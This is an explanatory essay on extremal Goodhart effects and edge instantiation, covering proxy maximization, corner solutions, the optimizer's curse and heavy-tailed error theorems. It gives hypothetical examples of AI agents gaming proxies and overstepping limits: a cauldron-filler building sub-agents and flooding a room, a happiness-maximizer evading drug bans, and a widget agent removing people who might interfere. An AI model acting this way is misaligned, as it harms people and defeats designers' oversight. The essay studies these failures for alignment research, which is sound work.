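# Extremal Goodhart Effects and Edge Instantiation: How Far They Depend on Choosing the Highest-Scoring Option

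## Proxies, maximizers and extreme outcomes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code. *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference entry on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), gives this as a case where line counts became an even worse measure of productivity than before.

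Extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation are ideas from alignment research that apply Goodhart's law to strong search. In extremal Goodhart, a measure and the thing it stands for diverge because the measure has reached values far outside the range in which anyone saw them agree. Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that, for almost any goal a designer could specify, the highest-scoring option will be strange and extreme. Writers usually illustrate both with a machine that takes the best-scoring option from an enormous set. Few real systems do exactly that, so it matters how much these concerns depend on it.

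### The basic terms

Suppose a company wants software that summarizes medical articles for doctors. The true objective, V, is what the designer wants, which here is how well a summary serves the doctor who reads it. The proxy, U, is the measurable score that the system optimizes instead, such as the output of a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to score texts. The option set is everything the system could choose, such as every text of up to 200 words. Argmax is the rule of choosing the option with the highest score. An argmax summarizer would output whichever of these texts the reward model scores highest, even if no person would ever write it.

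The base policy is the distribution of behaviour before optimization. For the summarizer, it is the drafts that an ordinary pretrained language model would produce, each with its probability. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours high proxy scores; keeping the best of 1,000 drafts applies more of it than keeping the better of two. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million result therefore scores 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* quotes this figure, then discusses what "a million random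 tries" means. That depends on how one draws the tries, so it helps to fix a base policy first.

KL divergence does this explicitly. For a base policy Q and an optimized policy P,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the options x. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as P puts weight on options that are rare under Q. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, natural logarithms in nats. If Q picks evenly among eight drafts and P always picks the same one, the divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or about 2.08 nats. A policy that samples from Q but only within its top fraction q has a divergence of log(1/q), so confinement to the best millionth costs 19.9 bits on this measure as well. KL divergence measures distance and ignores direction, however: confinement to the worst millionth costs the same 19.9 bits. And for a true argmax it can be infinite,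 because the winning option may be one that Q never produces.

### The expected-utility maximizer

The standard idealized agent in this literature is an expected-utility maximizer. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome an act will bring, it scores the act by a weighted average:

EU(A) = Σₒ P_A(o) · U(o),

where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent performs act A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it leaves the walker dry but encumbered in any weather, which is worth 5. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utilities are 5 for taking it and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the agent takes the umbrella.

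Expected utility maximization is an argmax over acts, with each act scored by its probability-weighted average utility. Uncertainty affects the choice only through these scores, so an act scoring 5.0001 beats an act scoring 5 as surely as an act scoring 500 would.

The same example shows that a designer could build a proxy that ranks every outcome correctly and still get the wrong act, because the values are badly spaced. Suppose the three outcomes keep the same order but are worth 8 (dry and free), 4 (dry and encumbered) and 2 (wet). Taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the agent leaves it at home.

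### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky hypothesizes that, for most utility functions we might try to formalize or teach to advanced agents, the maximum will lie at an edge of the solution space that is a "weird extreme" from our point of view. He expects the problem to resist most simple patches.

His main example began as a reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill all the space it could reach with molecular smiley faces. Here U is the number of smiles and V is human happiness. A given amount of matter yields the most smiles when each one is as small as possible, so the outcome that maximizes U contains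 no happy people. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

The designer's mistake in such a case is to overlook some of the options. *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who considers the options that come to mind, finds that making people happy scores highest on U among them, and concludes that a U-maximizer will make people happy. But the machine searches a larger set, which contains an option with a higher U and a far lower V.

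Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than any human does, and that molecular pictures would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that any finite set of labelled smiles and frowns fits many concepts, some of which include molecular faces, and that the data don't determine which one a machine will learn. Hibbard could still be right, since a good learner might generalize as he expects. Yudkowsky's second argument is harder to answer. He argues that even with a perfect classifier of human expressions, the maximizer would mass-produce human faces fixed in permanent smiles, because the classifier would correctly identify smiles whether or not anyone was happy.

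The argument has two stated premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. If this were false, a clever enough maximizer might end up pursuing what we meant, whatever U we gave it. The second, complexity of value, is that what people care about has no short specification. If it had one, a designer could write V in full and use it as U, and the most extreme solution would be the best one.

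The assumption that something selects the maximum is part of the definition, not of either premise, and Yudkowsky argues that it is hard to remove. Take an agent whose job is to fill a cauldron, with a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. No outcome can score above 1, but the agent still has a reason to go to extremes because it maximizes *expected* utility. It can raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% by building more agents to keep refilling it.

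All this is still a hypothesis. *Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody has yet written out convincing conditions for when optimizing U ruins V. It also notes that the smile example is asymmetric, since optimizing for smiles leaves no happiness even though optimizing for true happiness would produce more smiles than usual. The loss from an error in U also depends on how steeply value falls away from the peak of V, which is the subject of a separate claim, value fragility.

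### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with basketball as the running example. *Regressional* Goodhart arises from noise, because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. A scout who recruits by height therefore gets players whose ability is less exceptional than their height. *Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on a correlation but has the causation backwards, like a short person who takes up basketball in order to grow. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents learn what the proxy is and exploit it, as when hopeful players lie about their height. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy takes values so unusual that its previous relationship to the goal no longer holds.

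Regressional and extremal Goodhart are easy to confuse because in both, the option that scores highest on the proxy disappoints. Garrabrant's basketball example is regressional. It takes the best player to be 6 feet 3 inches tall and says that a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. Height helps, but picking on height alone neglects everything else that makes a good player. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), is an extremal example. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Seven-footers as a group may play worse than their height predicts and still play better than people of average height, but at nearly nine feet, more height no longer helps.

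Suppose the proxy U and the objective V follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. The expected V of an option that scores u is ρu. With ρ = 0.5, an option four deviations up on the proxy is on average two up on the objective, and one six up on the proxy is on average three up on the objective. The shortfall grows from two deviations to three, but expected V keeps rising. This is regressional Goodhart at every level, without extremal Goodhart. Someone facing only this kind of error should still take the option with the highest U, but expect less from it than the score suggests.

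*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law, since the proxy is no worse a guide at the top of its range than in the middle. The objection is useful here because it identifies a kind of error that gives no reason to stop short of the maximum. But whether the maximum is safe depends on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that when the discrepancy between measure and goal has a long tail, optimizing the measure can be counterproductive. The optimizer's curse, the tendency to pick whichever option one has most overestimated, can also favour bad options if their scores are much noisier than those of the others.

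*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces extremal Goodhart to two causes. The first is model insufficiency, where a simple curve fits the observed range well because the terms it leaves out are small there, but selection moves to a region where they are large. The second is a change in regime, where a different process generates the extreme cases, as Wadlow's pituitary disorder did. Similarly, wind speed relates to altitude in one way within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another above it.

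Ordinary data reveal little about whether a proxy still works at extreme values. So few people are close to nine feet tall that the correlation between height and basketball skill in the whole population would be practically the same whether those people played superbly or could not play at all. Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it lies in a drastically different domain from the one where the proxy was learned, whereas an argmax picks the highest-scoring option regardless of domain.

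### Where the maximizing happens

A system can be the product of strong optimization without optimizing anything itself. *Selection vs Control*, an essay by Abram Demski, gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well because people optimized its design, though it runs no search itself. Demski separates selection, in which a process tries many options, scores them and keeps one, from control, in which a system such as a guided missile gets only one attempt to hit its target. A controller may contain a search, as a chess program does, or be the product of one, or both. An AI system can therefore involve maximizing in the agent's own choices, in the training process, or when a user or developer samples outputs and keeps the best. Whether the worry about extreme outcomes requires a maximizer depends on which of these is meant.

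In edge instantiation's original form, the agent itself ranks every plan it can conceive by U. Here the worry does need something close to a maximizer, because a system that acts from learned habit, without comparing plans, has no top-ranked plan to choose. Yudkowsky replies that one hard-ranking stage is enough, so an agent that looks moderate from outside may still produce extreme outcomes. For example, an agent might accept any plan with an expected utility above 0.999, a threshold met both by pouring four buckets into the cauldron and by flooding the room. If the subroutine that proposes plans happens to minimize its own use of disk space, and the flooding plan takes up less, the agent floods the room although it was never trying to maximize water.

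In training, the options are settings of a network's weights and the score is the reward. The usual method, gradient ascent, changes the weights in small steps that raise the score, without ever listing the options. *Goodhart's Curse* argues that this is still selection, and that it follows and amplifies any upward error in the scorer. This can do harm even if the trained network doesn't maximize anything. Our medical summarizer could acquire a confident tone without any planning, just because the reward model overrates confidence.

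Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training generally does not produce an agent that pursues high scores for itself, at least when the method adjusts behaviour directly from reward without learning a model of the environment. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that such training may produce an inner algorithm that plans and optimizes reward. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, since Turner denies that training on reward must produce a reward-seeker and the objection is that it can. A trained system can exploit flaws that training already rewarded without being a maximizer, but it needs some search of its own to look for new ones.

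When a user draws many outputs from a model and keeps the best, the maximization happens outside the model. In Garrabrant's mathematical illustration of extremal Goodhart, someone samples points, keeps the one with the highest proxy score U, and increases the number of samples. The true value V improves at first, but eventually the winning point depends on the limits of what is possible rather than on the correlation between U and V. Manheim and Garrabrant require even less optimization, only a regulator who accepts anything above a threshold. A model with no goals or foresight can therefore produce the extreme output if someone samples enough. The base policy limits how extreme that output is likely to be. The best of 1,000 drafts is roughly a one-in-a-thousand draft, which is about ten bits of selection, and a text that the model would write once in a trillion attempts will almost certainly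 not be among them.

One product can combine all three. A company might train the summarizer against a reward model, let it search over outlines before it writes, and show each doctor the best of sixteen drafts according to the same reward model. If the company removed the search over outlines, the training and the choice among drafts would still select for the same flawed score.

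## Why the highest-scoring option tends to lie at a boundary

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org, Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. The system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. This explains the tiny smiles of the smile-maximizing machine.

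Maximizing a score often pushes the variables it omits to extreme values, but not always. If a variable has no effect on the score, maximizing doesn't favour any value of it. Suppose a manager judges a factory by the number of widgets it makes. If every colour of paint costs the same, nothing pushes the factory towards an odd colour. But paint takes money and drying time, so the factory makes the most widgets by leaving them bare. The omitted variable, the amount of paint, goes to an extreme because using less of it frees resources for making widgets.

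The claim is also less obvious when the objective aims at an ordinary value, a case that *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines. Let w be the number of widgets and let the score be −(w − 15)², so that 15 is ideal and more is worse. If accidents can change the output, the expected score is

E[U] = −Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)².

Ordinary factory management can bring the second term to zero. To raise the first, the agent has to make output increasingly predictable, for instance by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. It still makes a normal number of widgets, but it pushes the variance of that number to an extreme low. As with the agent that keeps refilling its cauldron, the incentive comes from maximizing expected utility. A satisficing rule, which accepts anything good enough, would not by itself reward the last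 reduction in variance.

### Linear scores and corners

In the simplest case, U is a weighted sum of the variables, and the feasible options form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces such as a triangle or a cube. From a point inside the region, a small step in the direction of the weights raises U, so no interior point can be the maximum. From a point on a face or an edge, a step along it usually raises U further, until a corner is reached. If several corners tie, every point between them ties too, but the best options always include a corner.

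If three goods share 12 units of a resource, the possible splits form a triangle with corners at (12, 0, 0), (0, 12, 0) and (0, 0, 12). A proxy that counts only the first good has its maximum at (12, 0, 0), and so does one that counts all three with weights of 1.01, 1 and 1. Omitting goods can therefore lead to a corner solution, but any linear score has its maximum at a corner whenever one weight is larger than the others, because the twelfth unit of a good adds as much to the score as the first.

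Now let the true objective V be the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the last. The best split is (4, 4, 4), with V = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. At (12, 0, 0), V is √12, or 3.46, the same as for an even split of only 4 units. A proxy with the right curvature but slightly wrong weights does far better. Maximizing √x₁ + √x₂ + 0.9√x₃ gives roughly (4.27, 4.27, 3.46), where V is 5.99.

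V falls faster as the allocation nears the corner. Suppose each unit added to the first good is taken equally from the other two. V is 5.66 when the first good has 8 units, 4.73 when it has 11, and 3.46 when it has all 12. The last unit causes half of the total loss, so a process that stops one unit short of the maximum avoids that half.

### The theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person cares about, so V increases in each. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also increases in each attribute, so the attributes compete for shared resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy U that increases in some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot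 then changes the world continuously, through feasible states, until U approaches its highest attainable level or grows without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the state converges, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an ignored attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and raise U, so the state could not have been the maximum. They add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the minimum can be an acceptable level.

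The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value u, the feasible states with V of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. An ignored attribute must also have a low enough floor. Fully optimizing U then drives V to u or below, however low u is. Diminishing returns satisfy the first condition if V and C are each a sum of one term per attribute and an attribute's cost never becomes negligible. In the three-goods example, no amount can fall below zero and √0 is 0, so V stops falling at 3.46. If V were the sum of the logarithms of the amounts, it would fall without limit as an ignored good ran out.

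The theorem holds for any optimization algorithm that runs until it can no longer increase U. This includes a blind hill-climber that takes small steps as well as an argmax agent that surveys every state. The theorem does not guarantee harm if the robot stops earlier.

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. V is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can go below zero, V is highest when all four are at 5, which gives V = 20. A system that maximizes a proxy containing only revenue and engagement takes both to 7.07 and the other two to zero, for a V of 14.1. If it starts from a random feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), where V is 16, V first rises towards 20 and then falls below its starting value. A designer who checked only the early results would see steady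 improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that V eventually fell whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

They also analyze two ways to make maximization safe. The first is to require the robot to hold every ignored attribute at its initial level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy U is then an equal gain in V. The second is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy much of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, so the person's safest move is to switch it off immediately. But V rises if the robot never wastes resources, the proxy always counts the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resource, and each update comes soon enough.

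Combining the two remedies leads to the true optimum. In the three-goods case, V is 5.69 at the starting point (1, 5.5, 5.5). Freezing the third good and maximizing √x₁ + √x₂ gives (3.25, 3.25, 5.5), where V is 5.95, and further rounds with other pairs approach (4, 4, 4). Each round can fully maximize its proxy without doing harm, because the goods outside the proxy are held fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that, in practice, it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

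### Patches and the nearest unblocked strategy

A designer who sees the split (12, 0, 0) might add a rule that the second good must get at least 4 units. The split that maximizes x₁ is then (8, 4, 0), and the third good still gets nothing. How much the rule helps depends on how far the goods can replace each other in V.

| Rule added to the proxy x₁ | Resulting split | V = sum | V = sum of square roots | V = cube root of product |
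|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (12, 0, 0) | 12 | 3.46 | 0 |
| At least 4 of the second good | (8, 4, 0) | 12 | 4.83 | 0 |
| At least 1 of the second and third | (10, 1, 1) | 12 | 5.16 | 2.15 |
| *Best split, for comparison* | (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

If V is the plain sum, the goods are perfect substitutes and choosing the corner loses no value. If V is the sum of square roots, they are partial substitutes, and each patch recovers some of the loss. If V is the cube root of the product, no amount of one good makes up for the absence of another, so a high minimum for the second good is worthless while the third is at zero. In that case, a small minimum for every good raises V more than a large minimum for one. But the designer needs the full list of goods to write such a rule, and the problem arose because the list was incomplete.

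Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site for alignment research, describes the same pattern in agents that plan. When a designer forbids the best-scoring option, the next best is often a similar option that the ban narrowly misses, because whatever made the first option score well usually applies to similar ones too. In the entry's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness starts planning to give people heroin. When its programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine, and when they penalize all known drugs, it looks for a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, the cauldron-filling agent may not move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it stays under the limit by building other agents, which then flood the workplace.

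The problem arises only if the search can find the neighbouring option and the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can check every chemical that makes people happy. Arbital also lists the condition that the designer cannot specify exactly what counts as a good result.

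These conditions do not include a strict maximum. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. When the organizers changed the rules, the program several times found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed. The post itself raises but does not answer the question of whether an AI could learn from enough example patches what people want their unwritten patches to achieve, without simply learning to manipulate those people. An AI that could do this would not need a complete list of bans.

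In the discussion below the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts the argument but sees it as a reason not to build systems that maximize an explicit objective with ad hoc penalties. He doubts that competent developers would try. Yudkowsky replies that their disagreement may be over whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expects that they will, even in designs meant to avoid it. Both accept the noughts-and-crosses condition, but they disagree about which kind of search future systems will contain.

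### Reaching the edge by sampling

A system that draws random candidates and keeps the best one approaches the boundary much more slowly than a planner does. The truncated normal distribution in *Goodhart Taxonomy* lets us calculate how slowly. Let U and V be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, restricted to points where U² + V² ≤ 25. The option with the highest U is (5, 0), where V is 0, the same as the average V of a single random draw.

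For a given score u, V would normally average 0.8u with a standard deviation of 0.6, but the circle cuts off everything above √(25 − u²). The cut-off is too far away to matter for ordinary scores. At u = 3.9 it reaches the average itself, and beyond that it forces V down as U rises. Numerical integration gives these averages for the winning draw:

| Number of draws | Winning U | Winning V |
|---|---|---|
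| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 million | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 trillion | 4.9 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 5 | 0 |

V peaks at around 10,000 draws and hardly changes between 5,000 and 20,000. Beyond that, more draws lower V. The highest-scoring of 100 million draws is no better than the highest-scoring of 100, and the highest-scoring of 40 trillion is about as good as the highest-scoring of four. A language model that wrote a thousand drafts a second would need more than 1,200 years to produce 40 trillion, and even then the highest-scoring draft would be better on average than a random one. A solver that uses the equation of the circle, by contrast, finds (5, 0) at once.

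These figures depend on the boundary's radius. With a radius of 3 instead of 5, V peaks after roughly a hundred draws, a realistic number for a user to request. The figures also assume that the relationship between U and V is well behaved inside the circle. If the score has heavy-tailed errors, hard selection can fail even without a boundary.

### Corners in reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in them. With finitely many states and actions, the possible frequencies form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

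A proxy reward U and a true reward V are two directions in this space, with an angle between them. Training on U starts somewhere in the interior and moves roughly in the direction of U. If the angle is below 90 degrees, V rises as well. Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope and turns to follow it in a direction that still raises U. V can fall along the face, but only if the angle between U and V is larger than the angle between U and the line perpendicular to the face.

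Suppose in two dimensions that both rewards are scaled to length one, the perpendicular to the face lies 20 degrees from U, and V is on the same side of U as the perpendicular. For each unit moved along the face, V falls by 0.34 if it is 40 degrees from U, but rises by 0.17 if it is 10 degrees from U. Each later face on the path is closer to a right angle with U, so V is more likely to start falling as optimization continues.

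To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, random environments and decision trees. They paired true rewards with proxies at various distances and optimized each proxy at increasing strengths. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, fully optimizing U did at least as well on V as any weaker setting they tried. The drops were larger when the proxy was farther from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to the future, but the number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% figure includes even very small drops and depends on how the researchers drew their rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs in real systems. It shows that the effect can arise without anyone designing a reward to produce it.

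They also derived a rule for when to stop. The designer supplies a bound θ on the angle between U and V, and training ends once the gain in U per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial rate in the interior. For θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the rate has halved. Beyond this point, at least one true reward compatible with the bound would start to fall. The rule prevented the drop in true reward in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for nearly all of the 10% average. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

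A small change in the reward can also abruptly change which corner is best. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a large reward M for reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there and never attempts the final goal.

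### When a boundary solution is harmless

Many good solutions lie on a boundary. The split (4, 4, 4) uses all 12 units, so it lies on the resource limit, though far from any corner of the triangle. In the setting of Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward also has a deterministic optimal policy, so a designer who could optimize V directly could choose a corner too. The result of optimizing U depends on whether U and V are highest on the same part of the boundary, or at least on parts of similar value.

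Options at the boundary can still serve the goal well if the proxy leaves out only things that nobody minds losing, or things that the counted goods can fully replace. The loss is also limited if the omitted attributes cannot fall far. There is no loss if the proxy captures the goal exactly, as in Arbital's example of chess, where a program can identify precisely which final positions count as a win. Its moves may look bizarre to a human player, but they are still good if they lead to checkmate.

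## How errors in the score decide what hard selection returns

A score can mislead even when no boundary or resource limit makes it conflict with the goal. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest estimate is likely to be one with a large positive error. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

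Suppose three options are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

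The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because the highest score then depends more on true value and less on error. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error). If they are three standard deviations apart, the chooser picks the best one 98% of the time and overestimates by 0.07 on average.

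In these examples the chooser still makes the best available choice, as a statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses. The mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value when valuing that choice. Researchers often make this mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two evaluated their policies with a method known to be too optimistic for this reason. Q-learning, which learns the value of actions by trial and error, has a similar bias in its estimates.

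### When some scores are noisier than others

The choice itself can go wrong if some estimates are less reliable than others. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, five options are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good options is usually about $12. Each bad option's estimate has a 37% chance of exceeding that, so the chooser picks a bad option about nine times in ten.

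Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The chooser starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the options are likely to be worth before anyone estimates them, then combines it with each estimate and ranks the options by the result. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has a normal error with standard deviation σ, then

corrected value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (estimate − m).

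With m = 0 and τ = $20, the correction reduces a reliable estimate to 99% of its size and an unreliable one to about 4%. An estimate of $12 for a good option becomes $11.88, while an estimate of $150 for a bad one becomes $5.77. A bad option now wins only if its estimate is above about $310, which happens roughly once in 400 choices. If all the estimates were equally reliable, the correction would shrink them by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged.

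Yudkowsky objects in *Goodhart's Curse* that this remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of the errors' variance, and that a wide enough search will find the flaws in either. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the chooser believes that every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 2. For one option in 1,000, the error's standard deviation is actually 100. Ten options have only a 1% chance of including one of these misjudged options. Ten thousand options will include about ten, and one of them will have the highest estimate about 97% of the time. The chooser corrects that estimate from about 155 to 149, but the option's true value averages 1.5. The best of the correctly judged options would have been worth about 38.

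One reply is that an agent can't do better than maximize expected value given its uncertainty. The *AISC team report*, from a group studying milder forms of optimization, accepts this for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function, but adds that the results can be very sensitive to the prior. *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* argues that a real system's prior will always be an approximation, since the system is a small part of the world it models. It favours calibration, or adjusting estimates according to their track record. A calibrated learner that has seen many overestimates will stop accepting similar ones. But calibration works only where there is a track record, so extreme scores remain a problem.

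### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

The proxy is U = V + X, where V is an option's true value and X is the error in its score. We assume that V is a standard normal variable and that X is independent of V, so the error has the same distribution whatever the option's true value.

If X is standard normal too, the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws has a score of about 4.6 and a V of about 2.3, on average. This is because the most likely way for two such normal variables to reach a high total is for each to contribute half. The selected draw is therefore only half as good as its score suggests, but still much better than a typical draw.

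Now suppose that X is symmetric around zero but has a heavy tail, with the probability of an error above t falling as 1/t² for large t. (A Student's t variable with two degrees of freedom, multiplied by √2, has this tail.) The winner of 1,000 draws now scores about 32, and its V is about 0.1. Nearly all of the score is error because a standard normal V of even 16, half the score, is practically impossible, whereas an error of 32 or more has a probability of about one in a thousand.

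| Draws | Winning U, normal error | Its V | Typical winning U, heavy-tailed error | Expected V at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 32 | 0.09 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,000 | 0.003 |

For the heavy-tailed error, "typical" means the score that one draw in n exceeds, because a few very large errors would dominate an average. Expected V peaks at a score slightly above 3, then falls towards zero as the score rises. Someone who knew the error's distribution would therefore choose an option scoring 3 over one scoring 32. They would still be maximizing, but over expected V given the score instead of the score itself.

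### Two theorems about selection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model optimization as conditioning on U being above a threshold t, so that only options above t are accepted. They prove two theorems about what happens as t rises without limit. Both require X and V to be independent.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It requires three things:

- V has a finite mean.
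- X is subexponential. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, the reason is almost always that one of them is enormous. It is a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. Formally, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V], so extreme selection on U achieves no more than picking at random.

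Theorem 6 covers error with a very light tail. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit.

The difference comes from how much a higher V helps an option pass the threshold. If the threshold is 10, an option with V = 0 needs an error above 10 to pass, while an option with V = 1 needs an error above 9. With an error tail of 1/t², the better option is only 1.23 times as likely to pass, and this advantage disappears as the threshold rises. With a standard normal error, it is about 15,000 times as likely to pass, and the advantage grows as the threshold rises.

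An exponential error lies between these cases. If P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ, one more unit of V always makes an option e (about 2.7) times as likely to pass. With V standard normal, expected V rises and levels off at 1. An exponential tail is light by the usual definition but does not meet the condition of Theorem 6.

If the error X is independent of V and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal and exponential errors, then expected V never falls as U rises. The option with the highest U therefore has the highest expected V, or ties for it, however many options there are. Choosing the highest-scoring option produces the failure only if the error depends on V or the logarithm of its density isn't concave.

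With heavy-tailed errors, however, the failure can occur without argmax. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold rule could describe a satisficing agent that picks at random among acceptable options. If the threshold is high enough, the agent does no better than if it picked at random from all options. They also prove that penalizing KL divergence from a base policy does not rule out this failure, although the scores of the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

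### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model but ask whether U still distinguishes better options from worse ones near the top. They calculate the correlation between U and V among the share α of options with the highest scores. If this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, further optimization becomes useless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If it becomes negative, further optimization does harm, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

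When V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero beyond a certain threshold. If the error averages 0.01, this matters little, because expected V levels off at 0.99 and V cannot exceed 1. When V and the error are both normal, the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of V's, the correlation remains substantial until α is around 10⁻²².

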